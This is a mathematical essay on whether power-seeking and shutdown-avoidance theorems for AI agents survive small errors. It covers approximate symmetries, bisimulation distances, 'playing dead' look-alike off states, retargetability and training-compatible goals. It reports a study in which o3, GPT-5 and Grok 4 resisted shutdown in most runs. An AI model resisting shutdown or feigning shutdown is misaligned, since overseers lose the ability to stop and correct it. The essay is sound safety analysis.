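Any three different rewards, high, middle and low, can be assigned to the three end states in six ways, two for each reward that "off" can have. The robot should switch off if "off" has the high reward and drive on if it has the low one. If "off" has the middle reward, driving on is better when δ is less than (high − middle)/(high − low). Driving on is therefore better in four of the six assignments when δ is below that fraction, and in only two when δ is above it.

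When the rewards are drawn uniformly, the middle one is equally likely to fall anywhere between the other two, so the fraction exceeds δ with probability 1 − δ. At δ = 0.01, in 99% of these groups of six, four favour driving on and two favour switching off. In the other 1%, four favour switching off and two favour driving on. This result is close to what Turner expected.

### Only near-ties escape the swap

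The swap argument fails for the rewards 1, 1, 0 because "off" and the left dock both have reward 1, so swapping their rewards leaves the reward function unchanged. With an approximate copy, the argument can fail only when one action's lead over the other is small.

As in the first section, let A be the set of options after the first action and B the set after the second. To put all discount rates on the same scale, we multiply each visit distribution by 1 − γ so that its entries add up to 1, as those of RSDs already do. A contains an approximate copy of B if an involution φ carries every member of B to within ε of some member of A. Two options are within ε of each other if no reward function with rewards between 0 and 1 gives them values that differ by more than ε. The smallest such ε is half the sum of the absolute differences between their entries.

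If r favours the second action by more than 2ε, so that best(B, r) > best(A, r) + 2ε, then

best(A, φr) ≥ best(φB, φr) − ε = best(B, r) − ε > best(A, r) + ε ≥ best(φB, r) = best(B, φr).

This is the earlier chain with an ε lost at each of the two steps that use the copy. The swap turns a lead of m for the second action into a lead of at least m − 2ε for the first, so φr favours the first action whenever m > 2ε. So in every orbit of reward functions with values between 0 and 1, at least as many functions favour the first action as favour the second *by more than 2ε*. If the rewards span a wider range, this margin grows in proportion.

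The previous section's example has one prize machine on the left and a choice of two on the right. If the odds of the left machine and one of the right machines round to the same whole percentage, they differ by at most 0.01, so ε is at most 0.01. Any reward function that favours left by more than 0.02 then has a partner that favours right.

The corridor from the discounted case works the same way. When the corridor is in front of the right room, the best match between the two sides has an error of ε = γ²(1 − γ), so the margin 2ε is about 0.16 at γ = 0.9, 0.02 at γ = 0.99 and 0.002 at γ = 0.999. A reward function that favours the left room by more than this margin, measured in reward per step, still has a partner that favours the right room.

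The factor of 2 is needed. In the robot's case, ε equals δ. If δ = 0.1 and the rewards are 1 for "off", 0.9 for the left dock and 0 for the right dock, driving on is worth 0.81, so switching off leads by 0.19, just under 2ε. Swapping the rewards for "off" and the left dock produces only a tie, because switching off and driving on are then both worth 0.9.

If "clear" means the same thing for both actions, it can be false that most reward functions with a clear preference favour the first action. In an example with δ still at 0.1, a lead is clear when it exceeds 0.2, the three rewards are 0.21, 0 and 0, and all the other states have reward 0. When "off" has the 0.21, switching off has a clear lead. When a dock has it, driving on leads by only 0.189, which isn't clear. One member of the orbit therefore clearly favours switching off, and none clearly favours driving on. To guarantee that most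 clear preferences favour the first action, the threshold for the second has to be higher than the threshold for the first by 2ε.

The argument extends to several copies. If there are n approximate copies, and the involution for each one moves the other copies by at most ε, then at least n times as many functions favour the first action as favour the second by more than 2ε. The result still holds with a third action available if the involution changes that action's best value by at most ε. This condition relaxes the exact one in the published theorems.

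### Checking Turner's sketch

If every available option changes by at most ε, the best value after each action also changes by at most ε. The ranking of two actions can therefore change only for reward functions that originally gave them values within 2ε of each other. So the probability that one action beats the other changes by at most the probability of such a near-tie.

Under a continuous distribution of rewards, two different options tie with probability zero. So if the two actions lead to no options in common, the probability of a near-tie shrinks to zero along with ε, which is enough for continuity. Turner expected the stronger property of Lipschitz continuity, which requires the change to be at most some constant times ε.

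This also holds under uniform rewards. For one option from each side, let c be the largest difference between their weights on any single state. The chance that their values lie within 2ε is at most 4ε/c. Summing over all pairs gives a bound proportional to ε.

However, the constant can be large. It is small for the robot because each option puts nearly all its weight on one state. If two actions instead lead to separate loops, each passing through 1,000 states, the value of each loop is an average of 1,000 uniform draws. That average is nearly always close to 1/2, so the two values differ by less than 0.01 for more than half of the reward functions drawn this way. An error of 0.01 is negligible for the robot, but it could reverse a large share of the comparisons between the loops. The modeller should therefore compare ε with the typical gap between the options rather than with 1.

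The continuity also fails if the two actions originally lead to the same state. Suppose both take the agent to state X with certainty. Both are then optimal under every reward function, because the definition counts ties as optimal. Let the first action instead lead to another state, Y, with probability δ. It is then optimal only if Y has at least as much reward as X, so its optimality probability drops from 1 to 1/2 for every δ above 0. The agent loses at most δ by choosing the worse action. Turner hedged the continuity claim with "in some appropriate sense", and requiring the two sides to have no option in common is one way to make that phrase precise.

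The second step of the sketch uses probabilities to derive a bound on orbits. When rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, every arrangement of a given set of rewards is equally likely. The probability that an action is optimal is therefore the average fraction of an orbit's members for which it is optimal. If that probability is 1 − η, the orbits in which the action is not optimal for half or more of the members have a total probability of at most 2η.

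Turner needs the phrase "extremely high probability" here. For the robot with two docks and δ = 0.01, η is about 0.34, so two thirds of the orbits could go the other way under the averaging argument, whereas the direct count of the end-state rewards gave 1%.

The argument works much better with 99 docks. If failed steering takes the robot to one of the other 98 docks at random, then at δ = 0.01 driving on is optimal with probability 0.985, so it is optimal for most members of at least 97% of orbits.

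But the exceptions can be extreme. One orbit consists of the functions that give 0 to a single state and 1 to all the others. If the 0 is on one of the 99 docks, switching off is worth exactly 1, and driving on is worth slightly less because the robot might slip into that dock. Only the function with the 0 on "off" favours driving on. So 99 of the orbit's 100 members strictly favour "off", whereas with perfect steering the theorem for several copies guaranteed that at most one in a hundred would.

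The lead in those 99 cases is about 0.0001. A slightly suboptimal agent could easily miss it, so it would be a mistake to infer that robots with these goals will switch themselves off. It would also be a mistake to keep quoting the theorem's fraction.

### Where the errors lead

Whether the conclusion survives depends on more than the size of ε. Suppose that failed steering switches the robot off instead of taking it to the other dock. The approximate copy still has the same error, δ. Driving on is now worth 1 − δ times the better dock's reward plus δ times the reward of "off". For any δ below 1, this is more than the reward of "off" exactly when the better dock's reward is.

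So driving on is optimal with probability exactly 2/3, as it was with perfect steering. The "most" statement is also true in every orbit, because swapping the reward of "off" with that of the better dock still turns a reward function that favors switching off into one that favors driving on. The risk of being switched off accidentally gives this robot no reason to switch itself off deliberately, although the risk of reaching the wrong dock does if that dock is bad enough.

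Noise that affects only the smaller side is often harmless too. In Ofer's example of the action that risks immediate death, allowing random choices restored an exact copy.

A different problem arises at γ = 1, where a tiny change in the transition probabilities can cause a large change in the RSDs. Suppose the robot can drive straight to either dock with perfect steering, but at every step in the dock there is a one-in-a-million chance of a power failure that turns it off for good. The robot eventually ends up off under every policy, so every policy has the same RSD, which puts probability 1 on "off", and all policies tie under every reward function. The probability that switching off is optimal therefore jumps from 1/3 to 1, and it would jump by the same amount for any smaller nonzero chance of failure.

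*Vector Bellman Theory for Multichain Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves that long-run shares vary continuously with the transition probabilities, provided that no positive probability falls below a fixed floor. A new leak into "off" violates this condition because it turns a zero probability into a very small positive one. Turner's sketch avoids the problem by referring to visit distributions. But a modeller who has estimated transition probabilities still has to work out how errors in those estimates affect the visit distributions.

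For an agent with γ below 1, the effect of the leak depends on how the chance of failure compares with 1 − γ. A one-in-a-million leak moves about 0.0001 of the weight from a dock to "off" at γ = 0.99, and about half at γ = 0.999999. In both cases, the robot gets the dock's reward until the power fails and the reward of "off" afterwards, so driving there is still worthwhile exactly when a dock has more reward than "off". The probability that driving on is optimal is therefore 2/3 at every discount rate strictly between 0 and 1.

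The ties at γ = 1 therefore come more from long-run averaging than from the robot itself. An agent that cares only about its average reward over an infinite future doesn't mind whether it spends its first million steps in a good dock. If every state in a model carries a small chance of permanent failure, the modeller should use a discount rate below 1 or a finite horizon.

### Claims that degrade and claims that break

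Economists have studied the same contrast between smooth and abrupt change. In *Random Expected Utility*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) analysed an agent that chooses among lotteries using a utility function drawn at random. A normalised visit distribution can be treated as a lottery over states, with the reward function as the utility function. The agent's choice probabilities vary continuously with the lotteries on offer if ties have probability zero and the random draw meets a standard technical condition on probabilities.

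The *Supplement to "Random Expected Utility"* (2006) covers the other case. It shows that continuity must fail somewhere if ties have positive probability, setting aside draws that make the agent indifferent to everything. The proof constructs a sequence of choices in which the agent picks a middle option with at least some fixed positive probability. In the limit, that option is an average of two others, and the agent never picks it.

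This second result applies to a single orbit. An orbit contains finitely many reward functions, and when there are three or more outcomes, each non-constant function gives some pair of different lotteries exactly the same value. For some choice of lotteries, a function drawn at random from the orbit therefore has a positive probability of producing a tie. The sudden failure for the rewards 1, 1, 0 is an instance of this general problem with finite lists of reward functions. The problem doesn't necessarily occur for every orbit in every environment. It doesn't occur for the rewards 1, 0, 0 because none of their arrangements produces a tie when the steering is perfect.

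The claim "driving on is optimal with probability about 2/3" survives small errors if the probability comes from a smooth distribution over reward functions, such as independent uniform draws. It may not survive if the designers will choose one of five specific reward functions and two of those make the actions exactly equal in value. In that case, it is better to compare the actions under each of the five functions and check the margins, which also takes less work than finding an involution.

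POWER is less sensitive to small differences between options than optimality probability, because it averages optimal values instead of measuring how often an option is optimal. At γ = 1, if every option available from a state changes by at most ε, the best value changes by at most ε under every reward function with values between 0 and 1, and so does the average. This holds even for a distribution concentrated on one reward function, with no condition about ties. For the robot under uniform rewards, POWER at the junction falls from 2/3 to 2/3 − δ/3, which stays above the POWER of "off", 1/2, until δ reaches 1/2.

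The ranking of states by POWER for most distributions can still fail. A distribution that always produces the rewards 1, 1, 0 gives "off" a POWER of 1 and the junction 1 − δ, and the distributions in its orbit favor "off" two to one, as before. This happens because the "most" statement depends only on the sign of the difference between the two POWER values, even though the values themselves change smoothly.

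The theorems' second half, which denies the reverse statement, is more robust than the first because it needs only one orbit with more members in favour of the larger side. Turner and colleagues prove that when the larger side has a useful option outside the copy, it is strictly more likely to be optimal under every continuous distribution that draws the states' rewards independently and identically. If the two sides have no option in common, this strict inequality still holds after any sufficiently small change, so such an orbit must exist.

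Both "most" statements are therefore false for the robot when δ is strictly between 0 and 1/2. The rewards 1, 1, 0 are a counterexample to the statement about driving on, and the rewards 1, 0, 0 are a counterexample to the statement about switching off. Driving on is still more likely to be optimal under independent uniform rewards. In every orbit, there are also at least twice as many functions that favour driving on as functions that favour switching off by more than 2δ.

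## Carrying a shutdown result over to a slightly different environment

An approximate copy relates two sets of options within one environment, but developers often test an agent in one environment and then run it in a slightly different one. In *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna work out when an agent that shuts down in the first environment will also shut down in the second. The two environments may have different numbers of states, so a relabelling can't always match the states one to one. Gunter and colleagues instead use a distance based on *bisimulation*, which compares states by the rewards and transitions that follow from them.

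### The bisimulation metric

Two states are *bisimilar* if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading into each class of bisimilar states. The slightest difference in a probability can break this relation. Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012), in *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a paper first presented in 2004, therefore replaced it with a distance. With a common choice of weights, the distance between states s and t is the largest value, over all actions, of

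(1 − γ) × (difference in reward) + γ × W(next states from s, next states from t).

W is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest possible sum of probability moved times distance moved when shifting probability between states to turn one distribution into the other. The definition is recursive, but one can compute the distances by starting them all at 0 and applying the formula repeatedly until they converge. Two states are at distance 0 exactly when they are bisimilar.

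A small example adapted from Ferns and colleagues has four states with one action each and γ = 0.9. Once the agent enters *good*, which has reward 1, or *dull*, which has reward 0, it stays there. States s and t both have reward 0. The agent moves from s to *good* with probability 0.50 and from t to *good* with probability 0.51, and otherwise moves to *dull*.

The distance x between *good* and *dull* satisfies x = 0.1 × 1 + 0.9x, so x = 1. Turning the next-state distribution of s into that of t means moving 0.01 of probability from *dull* to *good*, so the distance between the two distributions is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. The distance between s and t is therefore 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009. Ferns and colleagues proved that the difference in optimal value, multiplied by 1 − γ, is at most the distance between the states. Here the optimal values are 4.5 and 4.59, so that product is 0.1 × 0.09 = 0.009, which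 equals the distance.

If *good* had reward 0 instead, all four states would be bisimilar, whatever the transition probabilities. An involution between visit distributions, by contrast, matches states regardless of their rewards. In the candy environment, the swap argument pairs candy with chocolate even if candy has reward 1 and chocolate has reward 0. Under that reward function, their bisimulation distance is 1, the largest possible. Chocolate and the hug are bisimilar whenever they have equal rewards, which is the earlier test for merging states applied to a single reward function.

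Bisimulation can also match one state with several, whereas an involution can't. But it is stricter about actions, because it compares "left" in one state only with "left" in the other. (A looser version, known as *lax* bisimulation, compares each action with whichever action in the other state fits best.)

### From one environment to another

The same formula gives a distance between states of two different environments when each state's rewards and transitions come from its own environment. Gunter and colleagues define the distance between the two environments as the largest distance from any state in either one to the nearest state in the other, so the states don't have to be matched in advance.

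In the paper's first illustration, a state labelled 0.5 splits into two labelled 0.49 and 0.51, and some transition probabilities change slightly. If the labels are rewards and both new states lead where the old one did, each new state is a distance of only 0.001 from the original state at γ = 0.9. Going to shutdown as soon as possible is still optimal, and the average time to reach it barely changes.

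The theorem assumes that some states, such as "off", are designated *safe* and that the agent can't leave them. A policy is within ε of optimal if it loses less than ε in value from every starting state. Suppose that every such policy reaches a safe state in at most N expected steps, wherever it starts. Then there is a distance δ such that, in any environment closer than δ to the original, every policy within ε/2 of optimal reaches a safe state in at most N + 1 expected steps, provided that the new environment's safe states are more than √δ away from all its other states.

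The proof begins by merging bisimilar states in the original environment, which doesn't change the longest expected time to shutdown. The merged states are all some positive distance apart. If δ is less than half the smallest of these distances, each new state is near exactly one merged state, so the new states fall into groups. Because of the condition on safe states, no group contains both safe and unsafe states.

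Each unit of probability moved from one group to another adds at least a fixed amount to the distance between the two environments. Because that distance is very small, the chances of entering each group are almost the same in both. Optimal values are also close, so a policy within ε/2 of optimal in the new environment corresponds to a policy within ε of optimal in the old one. That old policy reaches a safe state in at most N expected steps, and a small enough change in the transition probabilities adds at most one more.

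As printed, the last part of the proof requires each new state to be far from every state except its own partner. The two halves of a split state don't meet this requirement, so the proof doesn't cover the paper's own illustration. Comparing the chances of entering each group of states, instead of each state, seems to fix this. The theorem also assumes that the same states count as safe in both environments. Suppose the original has two off states, both safe, and the new environment is identical except that only one of them counts as safe. The distance between the environments is 0, but an agent that prefers the other off state never reaches a safe state in the new one.

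The paper gives no formula for δ, and the permitted change can be very small. Suppose a robot powers down with probability 0.01 at every step, whatever it does, so it runs for 100 steps on average. Lowering that probability by 0.0001 adds a full step to the average. The permitted change shrinks roughly as 1/N², where N is the average number of steps, so the theorem is of little use for agents meant to run for a long time. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too narrow for practical use. Calculating the distance also takes a lot of computation for large environments, because the worst-case running time grows roughly with the fifth power of the number of states.

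### Playing dead

The condition on safe states rules out states that closely resemble "off" but that the agent can leave. Gunter and colleagues call going to such a state "playing dead", after similar behaviour by digital organisms in evolution experiments. They show that without this condition an arbitrarily small change can destroy the result.

The formal example redirects every transition that led to "off" to the look-alike instead. No policy can then reach the real off state, so the example shows that the condition is necessary but not that an agent would *choose* to play dead. A small variant of the example gives the agent that choice.

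A robot does a job worth 1 and then switches off, which earns nothing. In the new environment, it can go to sleep instead. While asleep, it can take an action that wakes it with probability 0.001 and gives it another job. At γ = 0.9, sleeping is worth about 0.009 and being off is worth 0, so an optimal robot sleeps after every job, for 1,000 steps on average, and never switches off. The two environments are about 0.0009 apart. Reducing the chance of waking can bring them arbitrarily close, but the robot's best choice is still to sleep as long as that chance isn't zero.

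The robot gains less than 0.01 by playing dead, so a policy that switches off properly is also close to optimal. As with the near-ties of the previous section, a tiny advantage determines what an exactly optimal agent does. The theorem's guarantee fails here because it has to hold for *every* nearly optimal policy, including this one.

The same problem arises in software verification. *Robust Probabilistic Bisimilarity for Labelled Markov Chains* (Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) compares a coin that always lands heads with one that has probability ε of landing tails on each toss. The undiscounted distance between them, which depends on whether they ever visibly differ, is 0 when ε = 0 and jumps to 1 for any larger ε.

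In *On the Continuity of the Probabilistic Bisimilarity Distance*, Fatmi, Kiefer and colleagues (2026) found exactly when such jumps can occur. There is no jump if one can run the two processes side by side so that they eventually either enter the same state or show a difference, while keeping the probability of a difference as low as possible. Otherwise, arbitrarily small changes can cause a jump. They also give a polynomial-time test for this condition and built it into PRISM, a widely used verification program.

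A developer could apply the test to a fixed policy to look for states that might let an agent play dead. But the test also flags any two separate, permanent off states that look alike, because the two processes never enter the same state. A flag doesn't show that the agent can leave an off state, so the developer would still need to check for a way out.

When the agent can still choose its actions, removing the discount can also make the bisimulation distance between two states infinite. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, define the distance at γ = 1 as the value of a game. One player picks an action in either state to expose a difference in reward, and the second player picks the closest response in the other state. The differences add up over the whole game, so a state where the agent idles for ever at reward 0 is infinitely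 far from one where it is off for ever at reward 1.

Zurek and colleagues prove that a one-directional version stays finite in some environments, but they assume that the agent can travel between any two states it could keep returning to. This assumption fails in an environment where the agent can either run forever or shut down irreversibly, so Gunter and colleagues' theorem still has no obvious counterpart for the long-run results at γ = 1.

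### One reward function at a time

The power-seeking theorems compare reward functions across an orbit, whereas the theorem of Gunter and colleagues starts from one reward function under which all nearly optimal policies shut down. Suppose a robot can idle at reward 0 or switch off for good and receive 1 at every later step, with γ = 0.9. A policy that switches off with probability p at each step loses 0.9(1 − p)/(0.1 + 0.9p) compared with switching off at once, and it is nearly optimal if this loss is less than ε. If ε = 1, p must be above 4/9, so the robot switches off in fewer than 2.25 steps on average. If ε is above 9, even idling forever is nearly optimal, and the theorem doesn't apply.

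Swapping the two rewards makes idling forever optimal, so the theorem doesn't apply to this reward function's partner in the orbit either. The theorem also can't carry a "most" statement from one environment to another. The distance between the environments and the permitted δ both depend on the reward function, so one would have to recalculate them for every member of every orbit. Even then, the result would cover only the members that favour shutdown.

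Under this definition of safety, there can be no matching theorem for agents that avoid shutdown. Gunter and colleagues point out that adding a tiny chance of shutdown to every step makes any agent reach a safe state eventually, though they don't regard this as a solution to AI safety. An agent can also resist shutdown for a while, or do harm, and still count as safe because it shuts down later.

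### Policies that stay the same

The first theorem applies to agents that are nearly optimal in the *new* environment, so it suits an agent that continues to train there. A policy carried over unchanged may no longer be nearly optimal. Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, bound how much value it can lose. At γ = 0.99, the bound is 200 times the distance between the environments plus 199 times the policy's loss in the old environment. Their distance gives rewards a weight of 1 instead of 1 − γ. The bound is very loose, because even if the two environments are identical, it only guarantees that a policy that loses 0.01 will lose at most 1.99.

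The second theorem of Gunter and colleagues concerns the probability that a fixed policy, such as a trained language model, ever reaches a safe state. The policy doesn't have to be optimal. Each state includes facts about the world that the model can't see and an *embedding*, the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the model. The actions are the tokens, or pieces of text, that the model can produce next.

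This theorem keeps the list of states fixed, so a new look-alike of "off" can't appear. Only the embeddings and the transition probabilities may change, and only slightly. The size of the whole change is the sum of two terms. The first is the sum of the changes in the transition probabilities. The second is the total movement of the embeddings, multiplied by half the number of states and by a bound on how sharply the model's output responds to its input.

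For small enough changes, the probability of shutdown falls by less than the size of the change times

(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states).

Here λ is the largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix for the states from which the agent can still reach safety. It is close to 1 when the agent can run for a long time before shutting down. With λ = 0.99 and one safe state, the multiplier is 10,100, so a change of size 0.000001 lowers the probability of shutdown by at most about one percentage point. A language model has an enormous number of possible states, and the size of the change also depends on that number, so a realistic change in the model's inputs will probably be too large for the theorem to cover.

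Gunter and colleagues expect this problem to get worse as models improve. A more capable model is better at telling a test from real use, so its embeddings of the two will be further apart even when the texts look similar to a person. Developers can at least measure the distance between the embeddings directly.

Experiments on older models show how much a change in wording can matter. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, discusses a study by Schlatter and colleagues in which models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. Three models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. When the prompt told them to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Adding an instruction is a much larger change than the theorem covers, so these results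 don't contradict it. But a developer who tested o3 or GPT-5 with that instruction and then deployed it without the instruction would see much more resistance than in testing.

Measuring the response to shutdown in many similar contexts is probably more useful for real language models than calculating the bound. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded conversation, which may come from a different agent, and records whether the agent under test stops, postpones shutdown, refuses, or asks to check the request's signature. A tester could move the request or edit the conversation before it to see how quickly the agent's willingness to shut down changes with context.

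## Replacing symmetry of the environment with symmetry of goals or training

The swap argument needs a way to turn every reward function favouring one action into a different one favouring the other. An exact copy guarantees that this is possible. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* assumes this directly. It treats a decision procedure as a function that takes a *parameter*, such as a reward function, and returns the probability of choosing each outcome. The procedure is *retargetable* from one set of outcomes, A, to another, B, if some rearrangement of the parameter makes it more likely to choose from B than from A whenever it was originally more likely to choose from A.

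Every orbit then contains at least as many parameters that favour B as favour A, because a rearrangement never turns two different parameters into the same one. (The rearrangement no longer has to be an involution. The original proof used that property to show that the swap redirects the agent, which the definition now takes for granted.)

The parameter needn't be a reward function. In one of the paper's examples, the procedure reads a number from 1 to 6. On a 1, Pac-Man walks into the ghost, and on any other number he ends up with a piece of fruit. Swapping 1 with any of the other five numbers changes the outcome from the ghost to fruit, and each swap gives a different number. So five settings favour the fruit and one favours the ghost. This ratio doesn't depend on the maze. If 1 to 5 led to the ghost and only 6 led to fruit, the ratio would reverse in the same maze.

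A procedure that always walks into the ghost isn't retargetable, because it ignores its parameter and no swap can redirect it. A procedure that always goes for the fruit also ignores its parameter, but it counts as retargetable from the ghost to the fruit because no parameter setting makes it choose the ghost, so none needs redirecting.

For a ratio of n to 1, the theorem requires n rearrangements. Each must redirect the procedure and lead to an allowed parameter, and no two may lead to the same one.

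The definition covers some environments without an exact copy. One is the robot that can switch itself off or steer for one of two docks, when failed steering switches it off. Swapping the rewards of "off" and the left dock redirects this robot under every reward function that favours switching off. If failed steering takes the robot to the wrong dock instead, no rearrangement of the rewards can do this, because the "most" statement is then false. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the robot does under every reward function, whereas the state diagram is enough to check for an exact copy.

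### Agents that don't maximise

A *satisficer* picks at random among the options worth at least some threshold. Suppose the ghost and two kinds of fruit have utilities 10, 5 and 0 in some order. The six arrangements divide as follows.

| Threshold | Favour the ghost | Tie | Favour fruit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| 3 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 |

The satisficer behaves like a maximiser at a threshold of 7. At 0 it accepts all three options, two of which are fruit. Turner and Tadepalli say that two thirds of the arrangements strictly favour fruit at a threshold of 3, but in their table only two of the six do, and the other four are ties. The theorem still holds because it allows ties.

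The paper proves similar results for agents that minimise utility, agents that draw a few options at random and take the best, and agents that choose better options more often. Its general theorem covers any procedure that depends only on the expected utilities of the options. The results therefore don't require optimality, which matters because Turner and colleagues had left for future work the step from optimal to learned behaviour.

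However, these proofs still depend on symmetry in the environment. To show that satisficers and the rest are retargetable, the paper assumes that B contains n copies of A and that each involution maps the full list of options onto itself.

Giving up optimality can even make the condition harder to meet. Suppose a robot that goes left can stay in either of two parking bays or shuttle between them for ever, while one that goes right must choose one of two bays for good. At γ = 1, shuttling is never better than staying in the better bay, so for a maximiser the two sides tie in every orbit. But a satisficer with a threshold of 0 accepts all five long-run options if no reward is negative. Three of them are on the left, so it goes left with probability 3/5 under every such reward function. A modeller who wants a result about satisficers therefore can't discard dominated options before looking for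 a copy.

### Montezuma's Revenge

The paper's longest example is *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and can move up, down, left or right, or jump. If a procedure picks its first action by the reward attached to that action, swapping rewards can redirect it from "down" to any of the other four. Most parameters then lead it to choose something other than "down".

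Now suppose the player dies unless it goes down. A procedure that chooses by where the player ends up will tend to go down, since death rules out most destinations. The game and the first move are the same as before, but the tendency reverses because the parameter now assigns rewards to outcomes instead of actions. Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying and less useful.

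They then ask whether an agent leaves the first room within 1,000 steps if its reward depends only on the final screen. Many more final screens require leaving than staying, because a player who leaves can visit more rooms and collect more combinations of items. If n is the number of "leave" screens divided by the number of "stay" screens, rounded down, the ratio is at least n to 1. This still relies on counting copies in the environment, which is simple here because the game is deterministic.

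A learning algorithm may not find those screens. Suppose the final reward is a weighted sum of the keys, swords, torches and amulets the player holds. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, never learns to leave the first room, whatever the weights. A better algorithm that explores three more rooms can find a sword there, in addition to the key in the first room. Turner and Tadepalli argue that if such an algorithm trains an agent to stay in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword, and swapping their weights makes the agent leave to get the sword.

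They assume that all weights are positive and different. The agent can also collect both items, which with positive weights is always worth more than the key alone. An algorithm that reliably found the best combination would therefore leave under every permitted setting, and the swap would not change its behavior. The swap matters only for an algorithm that explores well enough to find either item but not well enough to collect both. With negative weights, the agent does best to collect nothing, however the weights are rearranged.

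Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training algorithms are generally more retargetable, because an algorithm is useful when people can apply it to many tasks. This seems plausible for algorithms that explore, but it doesn't imply that people will train them on a representative sample of the possible rewards.

### Rewards that depend on features

Designers usually reward a few features, such as points scored, rather than writing a separate reward for each of a trillion states. Most rearrangements of a realistic reward function are therefore functions nobody would specify, so the requirement that rearranged parameters be allowed excludes most swaps of individual states. Turner responded by rearranging the weights on features instead.

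In Turner's small gridworld, an agent can go left to a blank square and then a triangle, or right to a blank square and then a circle or a star. It can stop anywhere. Counting states, the agent has two places to stop on the left and three on the right, so the theorem guarantees only that at least half of each orbit favors going right.

Now let the reward depend only on the shape the agent is standing on, with one weight for each shape and 0 for a blank square. If the weights are 3, 2 and 1, there are six ways to assign them. The agent goes left in the two where the triangle gets the 3, and right in the other four. For any three weights, going right is at least as good as going left in at least two thirds of the assignments. If all three weights are negative, the agent prefers a blank square and the two sides tie.

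Features can also weaken a tendency. If they record only whether Pac-Man is alive or dead, there are two weights, and swapping them turns a preference for life into a preference for death. The ratio of goals that favor life to goals that favor death is then 1 to 1, even if it was 1,000 to 1 when every final state had its own reward.

In other cases, a symmetry between states has no counterpart among features. Suppose the features are the agent's coordinates, x and y. Going left lets it stop at (−1, 0) or (−1, −1), and going right lets it stop at (1, 0) or (1, 1). As states, the two on the left match the two on the right, so the sides tie in every orbit. But the reward is now a weighted sum of x and y.

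| Weights on x and y | Best on the left | Best on the right | Better side |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | −1 | 3 | right |
| 2, 1 | −2 | 3 | right |
| −1, −2 | 3 | −1 | left |
| −2, −1 | 3 | −2 | left |

The first two rows are one orbit and the last two are another. Each orbit is unanimous, and they disagree, so neither "most" statement is true. Swapping a state on the left with its partner on the right reverses the signs of its coordinates, and exchanging the x and y weights can't do that. (If one regarded reversed weights as equally plausible, one could count sign changes as rearrangements too, and the sides would tie again.)

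Turner gives a sufficient condition for a symmetry to carry over: swapping two states and then reading off their features gives the same result as reading off the features and then swapping their labels. Shapes meet this condition, because swapping the triangle's square with the star's changes the agent's record of shapes exactly as swapping the labels "triangle" and "star" would. A modeller who uses features therefore has to check the environment, the features and the set of plausible weights.

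### Could the agent have had the rearranged goal?

An agent acts on the goal it has, and Thorstad argues that facts about rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". The most natural way to make these facts relevant is to say that an agent that wants to shut down has that goal by luck. A slightly different design or training environment could easily have given it one of the rearranged goals, most of which would lead it to avoid shutdown.

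Thorstad questions the word "easily". Suppose a person values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values produces a robber, but this doesn't mean the person nearly became one. Adding blackmail at −150 and murder at −500 raises the share of arrangements of the values that rank a crime highest from 1 in 2 to 18 in 24. The person is no more likely to commit a crime than before, because the number of possible crimes didn't affect how they acquired their values. Thorstad thinks the same applies to an AI system that is good at learning values, even if its training was far from perfect.

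The best reply is to concede that the count is not a forecast and to use it to measure how much training has to get right. If one arrangement in a million favours shutdown, training has to supply about 20 bits of information to single it out, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Chance won't supply that information. The person's upbringing did in the case of the old lady, but whether training does for an AI system is an empirical question.

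This reply supports the theorems less than their defenders might want. A one-sentence instruction to shut down on request contains more than twenty bits, so shutdown could be easy to teach even when the count is lopsided. A lopsided count is more worrying when training contains no information about shutdown, or when the system learns something other than what its designers meant to teach.

### Reward as a training signal

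Turner's own doubts concern the link between reward and goals. In the May 2022 dissertation *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner predicted that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world, and put the chance of unaligned AI wiping out humanity within fifty years at about 70%.

A year later, Turner added the note dismissing *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs* as practically irrelevant to alignment. Turner objects that the post gives a "cripplingly unrealistic" picture of what reward functions do in reinforcement learning. The theorems treat reward as the agent's goal, but in training, reward strengthens whatever in the network produced the rewarded behaviour. The trained network may end up pursuing something else, or nothing in particular. So even if most reward functions have an optimal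 policy that avoids shutdown, training on most of them may not produce a network that does.

The theorems are still mathematically valid despite this criticism. Turner still thinks they are informative about agents that have their own goals and choose by them, and in the same note credits the work on retargetability with treating reward more realistically. In that work, the parameter can be the reward used in training, and the outcome can be what the trained network does. But whether changing the reward would redirect the network then depends on the training process, and can't be determined from a state diagram.

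### Goals that training leaves open

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, address both Thorstad's objection and Turner's. They assume the agent learns a goal, which may differ from the reward used in training. The *training-compatible* goals are the reward functions for which the trained agent's behavior in the training states is optimal. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" were both compatible. When testers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

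Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state, where it can shut down or carry on but can't reach any state it visited in training. Because the agent has never seen any of the states ahead, rearranging their rewards doesn't affect which actions were optimal in training, so every such rearrangement of a training-compatible goal is also training-compatible.

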